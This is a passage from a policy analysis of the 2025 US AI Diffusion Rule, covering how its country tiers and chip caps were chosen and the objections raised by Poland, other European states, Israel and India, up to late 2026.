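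Without limits, the clusters might well have moved abroad. Cloud companies look for cheap electricity, quick building permits and subsidies, and CSIS points out that the countries offering these were not always closely aligned with the United States or beyond China's influence. Anthropic compared AI data centres to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which American companies first developed and Chinese companies now dominate, and noted that the US share of world chip production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. Since chips and electrical equipment were scarce, a large data centre abroad would often mean one fewer in the United States. Anthropic warned that the country could depend on foreign data centres for its own computing needs within three to five years.

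The comparison with solar panels is not very close. Foreign competitors took over solar panel production, whereas a data centre in Malaysia or Poland would still be full of American-designed chips, and an American company might own it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It told the Commerce Department that a chip shortage was holding back American AI developers. As one of those developers, it would probably have found chips easier to get under a rule that kept more of them in the United States.

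A national total was also poorly suited to this aim. Fifty thousand chips spread across dozens of hospitals, banks and universities are of little use for training a frontier model, but the same number in one building might be enough. A limit on the size of each cluster would have addressed the danger more directly. BIS partly recognised this when it exempted small buyers, but several medium-sized data centres could still have used up a country's allocation without any of them being close to large enough to train a frontier model.

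### Chips in return for security

According to the BIS preamble, the country caps were also meant to encourage companies to meet the conditions for authorisation. The Carnegie Endowment describes the authorised companies as gatekeepers, starting with the American cloud providers and later including local firms that had shown they could guard against theft and misuse.

Capping friendly countries made most sense in the Persian Gulf, where companies had money and cheap energy but also close links with China. CSIS notes that the rule also eased controls on companies in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, which had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip and would now be able to buy small quantities without one. CSIS thought the United Arab Emirates was well placed to benefit because it had already been through the G42 negotiations. Poland and Israel had needed no licence before,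 so the same terms were a new restriction for them.

The pressure could work only if capped countries had nowhere else to buy chips. Officials assumed they had no alternative, because China was still short of chips for its own needs and showed no sign of being able to export many. Rhodium Group listed this among the assumptions US policy depended on, and doubted it would hold for long.

Governments also had little to gain by cooperating. They could have their country's cap doubled by giving Washington assurances, but BIS described no procedure for joining Tier 1. Anthropic strongly supported the rule but asked for a way for countries with good data centre security and technology controls to move up to Tier 1. It proposed agreements in which governments would align their export controls with US controls, act against smuggling and remote access, and stop their companies from working with the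 Chinese military.

Anthropic wanted other parts of the rule to be stricter. It asked the government to lower the 1,700-H100 limit on purchases without a licence and to give BIS more money for enforcement. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary Anthropic published the next day, warned that smugglers could make repeated purchases just below the limit, although the limit applied to each buyer's annual total. Anthropic also opposed any pause while officials revised the rule. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, before the United States restricted it, and Anthropic expected more stockpiling of this kind.

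The rule had political support too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the Biden administration to go ahead.

### What BIS published about its choice

BIS gave two criteria for the 18 partners: their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and they had an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in desirable ways. BIS described those uses somewhat differently in two passages, and a country could easily meet one version and not the other. In one passage, companies would use AI to advance the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies, while in the other they would use it for activities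 with significant economic benefits.

Neither criterion came with a measure, a threshold or a list of evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not explain on its question-and-answer page how it had applied them, and its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) only lists the countries. A Portuguese official could conclude that Portugal met both criteria and have no way of finding out why BIS disagreed.

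### Testing the explanations

Analysts have therefore had to infer the criteria from the list. The table compares some Tier 1 partners with similar capped countries. In the four export-control groups, countries coordinate their controls on conventional arms, missiles, chemical and biological materials, and nuclear supplies. The last column refers to a group of 14 countries, often called the "Fourteen Eyes", that share intercepted communications. The group includes the United States and became widely known through documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

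| Country | Tier | NATO member | Export-control groups joined, out of four | In the 14-country intelligence group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Italy | 1 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Ireland | 1 | No | 4 | No |
| South Korea | 1 | No | 4 | No |
| Taiwan | 1 | No | 0 | No |
| Portugal | 2 | Yes | 4 | No |
| Poland | 2 | Yes | 4 | No |
| Switzerland | 2 | No | 4 | No |
| India | 2 | No | 3 | No |
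| Israel | 2 | No | 0 | No |
| Singapore | 2 | No | 0 | No |

**Export-control enforcement** is the explanation closest to what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote. CSIS suggests that the United States wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement closely matched its own, and that otherwise dependable allies may have fallen short. Formal membership of the export-control groups clearly did not decide which countries were capped. The table of country groups in BIS's *Part 740* marks Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Greece and Hungary, which were capped, as belonging to the same groups as Belgium and Canada, which were not. Taiwan was also uncapped, though it belongs to none of the four groups.

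A country can sign up to every regime and still enforce its laws badly. Spain and Portugal both apply the EU's regulation on exports of sensitive goods, but each has its own customs officers and prosecutors. BIS may have had private assessments of how well they enforce it. But its treatment of South Korea makes it hard to believe that enforcement alone decided the tiers. According to Rhodium Group, new US controls on chipmaking in December 2024 exempted partners such as Germany but applied to South Korea and Singapore unless they aligned their own rules with Washington's. Six weeks later, BIS put South Korea in Tier 1 and Singapore in Tier 2.

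Links with China explain the tiers less well in Europe than in the Gulf, where the G42 deal showed that Chinese investment and technology were a concern. A Chinese state company is the largest shareholder in Portugal's main electricity company, which might count against Portugal. But BIS put Italy in Tier 1, although Italy was the only member of the G7 group of large democracies to join China's Belt and Road investment programme, which it left in 2023. BIS also capped Lithuania, which had suffered Chinese trade retaliation for letting Taiwan open a representative office under its own name in 2021.

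CSIS suggests that BIS may have capped India because it has traditionally avoided alliances, and Switzerland because it is neutral. But Ireland is in Tier 1, though it is also militarily neutral and has the same entries in the table as Switzerland. Neutrality also can't explain the caps on Portugal, a founding member of NATO, or Poland, another member. In all, BIS capped 19 of NATO's 32 members.

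Diversion risk could explain the cap on Singapore, given the alleged server fraud and the country's role as a trading centre. CSIS also reports that countries in Southeast Asia and eastern Europe had been flagged as diversion risks. But BIS published no cases or figures showing that the risk was greater in Poland than in Spain. Within the EU, the tiers look more like a general judgement about a region, since ten of the 14 older members are in Tier 1 but none of the 13 that joined in 2004 or later is.

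**A role in the chip supply chain** is the obvious reason for leaving Taiwan uncapped, since TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips there. South Korea makes the memory they use, and Japan and the Netherlands make essential manufacturing equipment. The United States also needed these governments' help in restricting sales to China. Rhodium Group describes how Washington was still trying to persuade the Dutch and Japanese to stop their companies from servicing machines in Chinese factories, and capping those two countries was unlikely to help. But the supply chain does not explain why Spain and New Zealand were uncapped, or why Israel was capped even though Nvidia designs much of the networking equipment that connects AI chips there.

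**Intelligence ties.** CSIS notes that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the Western intelligence-sharing network, and that Tier 1 included all the members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A larger 14-country intelligence-sharing group also fits the list well, since all 13 of its foreign members were in Tier 1. Membership in that group separates Spain and Italy, which were in Tier 1, from Portugal and Poland, which were not. The other explanations struggle to account for that split.

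Adding the three Asian chip producers, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, accounts for 16 of the 18 partners. This combination fits better than any single explanation, but it is only a correlation. BIS's two criteria do not include intelligence sharing, and officials may never have considered the group. Both lists could simply reflect whom Washington has long trusted.

The remaining two partners are Finland and Ireland. Finland joined NATO in 2023, but many longer-standing members were capped. Ireland hosts the European headquarters and large data centres of several American technology companies, so a cap there would have been expensive for those companies, though BIS did not give this as a reason. Israel is the hardest exclusion to explain. BIS gave it the same cap as Yemen, even though Israel has a strong AI industry, an important role in chip design and close intelligence cooperation with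 the United States.

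## What did Poland and other European states object to?

The Polish government had no warning of the cap. Days before BIS issued the rule, Krzysztof Gawkowski, a deputy prime minister and the digital affairs minister, had told parliament that Poland would become a European leader in building "AI factories", large computing centres for AI. The first was due to be ready that year. His ministry then had to explain why the United States, Poland's closest ally outside Europe, had limited the chips these centres need.

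### Poland asks for a reason

The first official comment, on 15 January 2025, was fairly calm. Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, told Polish Radio that Poland was using less than 10 per cent of the new limit. He said the cap would not halt Polish AI development that year or the next but was a long-term problem (Notes from Poland, 2025). CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025) has a fuller version of the remark, in which Standerski blamed the uncertainty on arbitrary US decisions, "often detached from established trade rules". He added that the Polish embassy in Washington had asked why the country was in Tier 2.

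Later that day Gawkowski was blunter, calling the decision incomprehensible, asking the foreign minister to take urgent measures and telling reporters that Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally. His ministry said that nobody had consulted it at any stage, according to *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a report by the Polish state news agency PAP. A deputy foreign minister spoke to the US ambassador, Mark Brzezinski, and the foreign ministry announced that the American side had promised political and technical consultations, but it did not announce a reason for the cap. The Biden administration left office five days later.

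On 27 January three Polish technology associations wrote to the US embassy in Warsaw to ask the new administration to move Poland into Tier 1. The Polish Information Technology Society's *A letter from the Polish ICT industry* conceded that the limits did not affect any specific AI project at the time. The associations based most of their case on the alliance, noting that Poland guards NATO's eastern border, faces Russian hybrid attacks, buys large quantities of American weapons and sent soldiers to Afghanistan and Iraq. They also asked whether the rule restricted exports of AI models from Poland. In practice it hardly would have, because no Polish developer was near the training threshold above which the rule controlled model weights.

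The government meanwhile took the matter up with the Trump administration. According to Polish Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025), Standerski told a parliamentary committee on 6 February that the new administration would review comments until 15 May, and warned that the cap could also affect investment elsewhere in Central and Eastern Europe. Gawkowski raised the cap with Vice President JD Vance that month at the AI Action Summit in Paris. By March, Standerski saw "a big chance" of a move to Tier 1. He told Reuters (Barbara Erling) that the outgoing administration "was unable to provide us with a specific reason" for Poland's placement. The White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

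### The Baltic states and the EU institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had reacted on the day BIS issued the rule. In their *Joint Statement*, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, argued that the EU should be able to buy advanced AI chips without limits. They called such purchases "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to discussing them with the next one.

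Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were all in Tier 2. Their foreign ministers warned that the list risked "creating artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and undermining national AI industries (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*).

Members of the European Parliament raised the same point in an oral question to the Commission, which they debated on 11 February. They argued that the tiers divided the member states and jeopardised the EU's common approach to AI. The Parliament's briefing for the debate, *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), lists 17 affected members, the figure most European coverage used. The 17 include Cyprus, which was in fact in Tier 3. The procedure did not provide for a resolution, so the Parliament took no formal position.

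Eight days later, members of its trade committee pressed a senior Commission official, Leopoldo Rubinacci, for the reasons behind the list. Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy* describes several of them as surprised, even annoyed, that he had so little to tell them. "The United States has simply not given us an explanation for their choice," Rubinacci said. The Commission was trying to negotiate, but the talks were on hold while the new administration decided on its AI policy.

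DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a European trade association for technology companies, also objected. It told BIS on 12 May that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally and strained the transatlantic partnership. It asked the administration to abandon the approach, whereas the Polish associations had asked only for better treatment under it. The next day the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

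### Portugal and Switzerland

BIS put Portugal in Tier 2, although Spain, France and Italy were all in Tier 1. The decision surprised the Portuguese government, which sent counter-arguments to the US authorities, according to a source quoted in ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal's chip purchases*. The newspaper suspected that Portugal's ties with China were the reason for the Tier 2 placement. It asked the US embassy in Lisbon, which replied, "We have nothing to share on this", and encouraged anyone interested to submit comments to BIS.

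Nobody in Portugal was buying chips on a scale close to the cap. The national supercomputer, Deucalion, has about 130 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip the rule covered. Rui Oliveira, director of the computing centre that runs it, said that a Portuguese purchase of 1,000 H100 GPUs would get wide media coverage. He worried more about a map of Europe on which Portugal stood out from all its neighbours, because investors would wonder what was wrong with the country.

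One possible example of such damage is a planned data centre near Lisbon, which the Spanish property company Merlin cut to a third of its intended capacity in spring 2025. Merlin removed 72 megawatts from its Portuguese plans and added 78 in Madrid, Spain not being subject to the caps. ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (2025) attributes this to the US restrictions. But the remarks it quotes from Merlin's chief executive do not mention chips, and property companies move projects for many reasons.

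Switzerland is outside the EU and relied on its own diplomacy. The economics minister, Guy Parmelin, told a Swiss newspaper, "We first need to understand the reasons for this," and asked whether Washington had security concerns or wanted to slow the country's development. In April 2025 the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs confirmed that it had hired the American law firm Akin Gump to help win full access to AI chips. According to Swiss newspapers cited in Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*, the contract also covered any lobbying against the 31 per cent tariff that President Trump had just announced on Swiss goods. That month the government also adopted new export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, to match those of its main trading partners. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use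 goods* (2025) attributes the change to deadlock in the international control groups and does not connect it with American chips.

The Swiss had more reason than the Portuguese to worry about the cap on chip numbers. Their Alps supercomputer contains 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with an H100-generation processor, so it is equivalent to more than a fifth of a country's allocation. BIS would not have counted it because it was already in place, but the machine's operators told Swissinfo that continued restrictions might affect an upgrade planned for between 2028 and 2032.

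CH++, a Swiss organisation that promotes science and technology, calculated that Switzerland's allocation would cover about 16,500 of the newest chips, each roughly equal to three H100s. It also said the country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60 per cent of that allocation, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. The estimate for the companies does not fit well with the low-volume exemption. Sixty per cent of the 790 million TPP allocation is 474 million, or about 24 million for each company over three years, which is less than the exemption allowed each buyer in a single year. A company with average demand in this group could therefore have bought all the chips it needed without a licence.

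### What the cap would have cost Poland

Poland's own figures show that the cap would not have limited the country in 2025. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that Poland had about 5,000 advanced GPUs, mainly in universities and research centres. That is a tenth of the allocation, which fits Standerski's remark. Poland had even more room to grow than this comparison suggests, because the full allocation was available for new purchases. In May 2025 the foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said the two-year quota was five times what Poland needed. He called the affair "a storm in a teacup", according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*.

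PISM expected the limits on American cloud companies to hinder data centres in Poland as well. That seems unlikely in the near term, since one very large American company could have placed 70,000 H100-equivalents in Poland, fourteen times as many chips as the country had.

The long-term objection is stronger, and Poland's later plans support it. In July 2026 the country entered a joint EU procurement for "AI gigafactories", very large publicly supported data centres. Poland wants to host one with at least 75,000 AI accelerators, the kind of chip the rule covered (Erkul Dayanç, 2026, *Poland joins EU initiative to build AI gigafactories*). Even if these were all H100s, the site would need one and a half times the country allocation. If they were GB300s, the newer Nvidia chips in CSIS's conversion, the allocation would cover 13,200, less than a fifth of the site.

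National authorisation could have solved this by letting one vetted company install about 84,400 GB300s by 2027, but the project would then have depended on BIS approving its operator. The project is still only a bid. The EU expects to choose seven sites, sign contracts in early 2027 and open the centres in 2028, and BIS never set a cap for 2028.

Portugal faced the same difficulty earlier. In May 2025 the Commission was inviting interest in gigafactories of more than 100,000 chips each, twice the standard country allocation. An official told ECO News that access to the supply chain was among the "relevant practical considerations" for any large project, but that limited access did not bar a country from taking part. Spain could have offered a site without facing a chip cap.

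Standerski made another economic argument, which applies even if no country reaches its cap. A government buying a supercomputer plans several years ahead, but BIS had set allocations only up to 2027, and a new president could change them at any time. In remarks translated in Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), he said this caused problems for planning and public procurement in Poland and elsewhere in Europe. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs an AI centre at the Swiss technical university EPFL, complained that he could not plan five years of purchases without knowing whether the orders would go through. This seems the strongest of the economic complaints, although the rule's rapid withdrawal added to the same uncertainty.

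Some Polish critics worried less about the number of chips than about what Poland could do with them. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that Tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He had read the rule correctly, since BIS wanted the largest training clusters to stay in Tier 1. PISM thought 50,000 advanced GPUs would probably be enough to train a useful generative model, but not to keep pace with the leading models for long. In 2025 no Polish company had, or could afford, a cluster that the rule would have stopped, so what Poland lost was future options.

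### A single market in two tiers

Goods move between EU countries without customs checks, and a company from one member state can set up in another on the same terms as local firms. The tiers conflict with both arrangements. Davies (2025), in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, gives the example of a buyer who orders chips in Germany and wants to take them to Austria, a capped country. It is unclear whether the importer would still need a licence, since nobody would inspect the lorry at the border.

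A Tier 1 buyer would generally have needed US permission to send chips on to a capped EU country. US controls also apply when chips move from one foreign country to another, and Tier 1 buyers had to promise not to pass them on without permission. The lack of border checks would have made a breach easier to hide, but the shipment would still have been illegal under US law. German and Austrian companies would therefore have had to restrict chip shipments within a single market where goods otherwise move freely.

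The rule on headquarters caused a more direct conflict, because a Polish subsidiary in Berlin would have needed a licence that a German competitor there would not. An EU member state could not normally treat the two companies so differently. The commissioners and the Baltic ministers complained that a foreign regulation would disrupt the EU's legal order. The EU treaties do not bind the United States, and neither group accused Washington of breaking the law.

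Cloud services would have reduced the practical harm, because businesses in capped countries could still have rented computing power elsewhere in the single market. A Polish hospital, for example, could have used a data centre in Frankfurt for anything short of training one of the most powerful models. But the data centres, and their jobs and tax revenue, might have been concentrated in the ten uncapped EU members.

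The European objection to the split is strong on the question of enforcement, even though it identifies no breach of law. Each member state enforces export controls with its own officials, so chips bought anywhere in the EU could leave through a country that enforces them badly. Washington could have defended the split for that reason, but the risk is an argument for a common EU standard or for checks where goods leave the EU. A cap on Austria would have done little to stop a dishonest buyer in Germany from sending chips out through Austria. BIS had to trust German companies to keep their promises in any case, and the open border made that trust more important.

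### A loyal ally in the second tier

Polish politicians mostly saw the rule as a judgement on Poland's alliance with the United States. President Andrzej Duda said that the United States had not counted Poland among its most trusted friends. Jarosław Królewski, founder of the Polish AI company Synerise, said the rule might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War. Sikorski said in May that the annoyance had been about the existence of "some categories and groups".

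The grievance was easy to understand. Poland spent about 4 per cent of its economic output on defence in 2024, the highest share in NATO, and much of the money went to American manufacturers. The US government was also willing to sell it F-35 fighter jets, which contain some of the most sensitive military technology the United States exports. If the US trusted Poland to protect that technology, it would be hard to justify doubting that Poland could protect servers.

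The Polish associations' letter discussed Poland's loyalty at length but contained little about preventing diversion, which was what BIS had said it was looking for. A loyal ally can still have too few customs investigators. Pablo Chavez and Matthew Eitel made a more relevant case in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European security. They wrote that Poland and the Baltic states belonged to the main export-control systems and had made commitments to prevent diversion. They urged Trump, if he kept the rule, to announce the four countries' promotion at the Munich Security Conference in February. Chavez had held senior policy posts at Google and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in Poland, according to the article. Microsoft was also lobbying for these countries.

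Chavez and Eitel also proposed that the US government publicly state any genuine security concerns and set standards that a country could meet to reach Tier 1. If BIS had found gaps in Polish enforcement, Poland could then have disputed the finding or fixed the gaps. The Polish embassy, the Swiss economics minister and the Commission all asked for reasons, but none reported getting an answer.

Writing in Small Wars Journal, Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła blame the reaction mainly on hurried and poor communication, since the rule did not signal any American retreat from Poland. Earlier consultation would probably have softened the tone of the reaction. But officials would still have needed to explain the decision to the Poles, and there is no sign that those who met them had a reason to give.

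Leaving the ranking unexplained also made it easier for the US to bargain over unrelated matters. Eitel told Euronews that the Trump administration might refuse to raise a country's cap unless the country met NATO spending commitments and supported European peacekeeping in Ukraine. Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, doubted that Trump could use the caps to win concessions on EU technology regulation, because security-minded officials around him would object. The rule ended before either prediction could be tested.

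The clearest American response came from the next administration, made up of political opponents of those who wrote the rule, which agreed with the critics about the country rankings. On 13 May 2025, BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not explain why Poland had originally been placed in that tier either.

### The $40 billion promise and access in late 2026

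The Commission welcomed the withdrawal and repeated that EU countries should be able to buy American AI chips without limits, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. In Poland, Sikorski credited his talks with US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, while other politicians credited a meeting between Trump and Karol Nawrocki, then a Polish presidential candidate. Polish Radio's Washington correspondent dismissed the second claim, according to the broadcaster's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025).

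Three months later, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres as part of a trade deal, set out in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August. The EU also planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with those of the United States, according to the copy published by the US Department of Commerce. At the price of about $23,500 per H100 implied by Anthropic's figures, $40 billion would buy 1.7 million H100s, or 34 country allocations. The statement treated the EU as a single buyer, as the Commission had wanted in January.

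The wording states an intention, and the Commission cannot order private companies to buy chips. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily, in *USEU Trade Framework Includes Export Control Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025), inferred that the United States would hold back the chips until the EU had tightened its security rules. But most European buyers needed no US licence then, so Washington had no general restriction to lift. The threat of future restrictions may have mattered more. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes such European purchase promises as attempts to avoid higher tariffs and export controls.

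Polish worries returned in March 2026, when Reuters reported that US officials were discussing new conditions on chip exports. *Donald Trump chce ograniczeń w eksporcie chipów. Polska może poważnie ucierpieć* ("Donald Trump wants restrictions on chip exports. Poland could suffer badly"), an article in the leading Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, reported that purchases of up to 100,000 chips might require guarantees between governments. BIS withdrew its draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule the same month.

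In June the dispute shifted from chips to AI models. After a US order restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, Virkkunen again insisted that Europe was "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The administration lifted those controls at the end of the month but kept the power to reimpose them, Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a republished Axios story, reported. The week before, the EU had joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. Greece, which BIS had capped in 2025, also joined in its own right, as did Germany and the Netherlands, according to Korba's *Europa idzie na wojnę z Chinami*.

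Poland's access to advanced chips is now roughly what it was at the end of 2024. The regulation of November 2026 removed the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for five countries, none of them in Europe. Poland remains exempt from the older requirements that apply to about 40 other countries. A Polish company can therefore normally buy any number of advanced chips without a US licence, unless it has a parent company from China or another Tier 3 country. Under the main new restriction, a data centre anywhere in the world needs US permission if it uses newly restricted chips to give companies from China and other Tier 3 countries access to more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100-equivalents. BIS can also add countries to the licensing list, as National Law Review notes, and it could do so before Poland's gigafactory opens, which would be in 2028 at the earliest.

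## What did Israel, India and other capped states object to?

The cap was far above what anyone was buying in Poland and Portugal, so the argument there was mostly about their rank in the tier system. Israel was in a similar position. But companies had announced data centres in India, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf that needed many times more chips than the country allocation allowed. The governments with the largest building plans still mostly avoided a public dispute, while Israel's prime minister asked for an exemption in person.

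### Israel counts its chips

On 15 January 2025, two days after BIS issued the rule, the AI subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, discussed it. Members had requested the meeting earlier because Israel was slipping in international AI rankings, according to the official minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 9 מישיבת ועדת משנה של ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025), though the technology news site CTech called it an emergency discussion in *Israel moves swiftly to acquire AI chips before Biden export limits*. The chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, a former science minister, complained that Washington had put Israel in a group of some 150 countries that included Yemen.

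The officials who testified were less worried about the number of chips. Ziv Katzir, the head of the national AI programme, said that 50,000 chips a year was eight to ten times what Israel used, mistaking the three-year cap for an annual one. His figures imply purchases of 5,000 to 6,250 chips a year, so the cap was about three times what Israel would buy by the end of 2027 if demand stayed level. He expected no threat to Israeli research and development for two or three years, but he was troubled by the group of countries to which Israel now belonged.

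Ariel Sobelman, a researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, wanted the state to build a much larger supercomputer than the one it was planning. The planned machine would have about 2,000 chips and a budget of about 290 million shekels, while his would cost about 4 billion shekels. The chair endorsed his proposal in her closing recommendations. By the committee's conversion, his machine would have 304.6 million TPP, or about 19,200 H100-equivalents. Even this machine would have used only 39 per cent of Israel's allocation.

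Elad Dvir, a lieutenant colonel who led the defence ministry's AI branch, told the committee that neither the ministry nor the country was anywhere near the cap. He objected instead to the prospect of having to explain to the United States what the ministry did with its chips, and he expected defence users to face most of the restrictions. The ministry was therefore bringing forward purchases it had planned for 2026 and 2027. CTech also quoted him as saying that Israel was gradually losing its security independence, but the minutes show the chair saying something close to this and Dvir agreeing.

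Some warnings went well beyond this evidence. In CTech's *Israel’s defense AI ambitions caught in the crossfire of U.S. chip policy*, Sobelman predicted that attacks on terrorists might fail because military computers would be too slow. This prediction is hard to reconcile with Dvir's testimony about quantities, although a slow licence could have delayed a particular project.

### Designed in Israel, rationed in Israel

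Ynetnews' *Left out of the future* argued that Israel was part of America's own technological spearhead, because Nvidia's large Israeli research centre grew out of Mellanox, a local company Nvidia bought, and Intel acquired the Israeli AI chip designer Habana Labs. At the Knesset, the AI consultant Uri Eliabayev asked how Israelis could be good enough to develop the technology but not to buy it back. He pointed out that the United States was willing to sell Israel F-35 fighters.

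The rule would not have stopped chip design work in Israel, because its manufacturing exception let companies receive chips for developing AI hardware. Knowing where a chip was designed also does little to help an export-control officer judge whether a local buyer might resell it. The complaint was more useful as a bargaining position. Eliabayev wanted Israel to ask American technology companies with research centres there to press Washington for Tier 1 status, and those companies had good reason to keep their Israeli engineers content.

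A lawyer writing in The Jerusalem Post doubted that Israel would lose much, since it had little room for vast data centres and was better at designing chips. The lawyer also expected the cap to matter less as chips improved, but it would have mattered more, because BIS capped computing power rather than the number of chips.

*Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*, in Israel's main business newspaper, Globes, identified the 7 per cent limit as a more likely source of economic harm, because it gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google a reason to build their data centres in other countries. Most Israeli buyers would have stayed below the 1,700-chip limit for purchases without a licence. Government ministries also feared that Israeli founders would set up new AI companies abroad.

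### Netanyahu asks for a waiver

On 7 February in Washington, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, for a waiver exempting Israel from the controls, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). Lutnick discussed the request but promised nothing. A senior administration official told Axios, "We can't start making exceptions right now," citing national security.

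Netanyahu was more optimistic, saying three days after the meeting, "They plan doing it." Globes was sceptical, noting that the subject had not come up in his conversation with Trump. It expected the United States to demand something in return, probably laws to stop technology leaking to China.

Israel and the United States had already set up a working group in 2022, called Trusted Technologies, to deal with research security, export restrictions and the monitoring of foreign investment. Farkash-Hacohen, who had helped start it as a minister, told the Knesset committee that the following government had let it fade. An official from Israel's National Security Council replied that the group still existed and had been active until about the time of the US election.

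This unfinished agreement is the most specific explanation anyone has offered for Israel's place in Tier 2. It fits Israel's record, since the country belongs to none of the four main export-control groups and Chinese companies have built some of its infrastructure. Globes extended the explanation to all the capped Western countries. That is much less convincing, because Poland and Austria apply the same EU export regulation as Germany. BIS never confirmed the explanation for Israel or for the other countries.

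When the Commerce Department signalled in May that it would drop the rule, Israeli Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich praised the change, Israel National News reported. Others doubted that it would help Israel soon. Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* reported that the administration seemed to be planning separate deals with each country and that Israel was low on the list. The US trade representative was handling chips together with tariffs, so about a hundred governments were competing for the same officials' time.

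Israel was ready to compromise on its own export controls outside a trade agreement, but Globes described the US as stalling. The US wanted Israel to control exports by more of its technology companies and to screen Chinese investment more strictly. Israel's National Security Council and two ministries were each holding their own talks.

The administration stopped enforcing the caps without replacing them, although the pessimists had assumed that new limits would follow immediately. Israel also kept its exemption from the 2023 controls. Israeli companies could therefore keep buying chips without a licence, even though their government had not obtained the agreement it wanted.

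### India says little

The Indian government said little in public about the rule. On 16 January unnamed officials told the news agency PTI that the commerce and technology ministries were looking into it. "We are evaluating the impact," they said, according to Rediff Money's *India Assesses Impact of US AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025). When a newspaper interviewer asked the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, whether India had plans for its own GPU given the restrictions, he said the government was consulting the industry about one (Das Gupta, *Consulting industry for developing GPU, says minister Ashwini Vaishnaw*).

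The more critical remarks in the Indian press came from outside the government. The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, warned that uncertainty about licences and trade talks could hinder large AI projects. Its president, Ashok Chandak, conceded that the controls might have no significant effect in the short term and noted that Trump could amend them before they applied.

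India had reason to avoid a quarrel because it was already negotiating with the United States. On 6 January, a week before BIS issued the rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was in New Delhi. The two governments were developing a framework for investing in each other's AI industries and for "aligning protections around the diffusion of AI technology", according to the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025). Such protections closely resemble the assurances for which BIS could double a country's cap. The White House did not mention the coming cap.

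India could also point to better treatment in 2018, when the Commerce Department placed it in the top tier of another licence exception, Strategic Trade Authorization. This exception lets trusted countries receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2025) still listed its 2018 placement among the achievements of the defence relationship in a January 2025 briefing paper.

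### What the cap meant for Indian plans

The Indian government's own programme would have fitted easily within the country's allocation. The National AI Mission, backed by 100 billion rupees over five years, planned to work with private companies to build infrastructure with more than 10,000 GPUs. If the chips were H100s, they would have used about a fifth of the allocation.

Private plans were of a different order. Data centre developers usually announce electrical capacity and not numbers of chips, so comparing their plans with the cap takes a rough conversion. An H100, with its share of the server and network equipment, needs about 1.4 kilowatts. A country's whole allocation would therefore draw:

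50,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 70 megawatts (MW)

Newer chips do more calculations for each watt, so they would reach the cap in an even smaller building.

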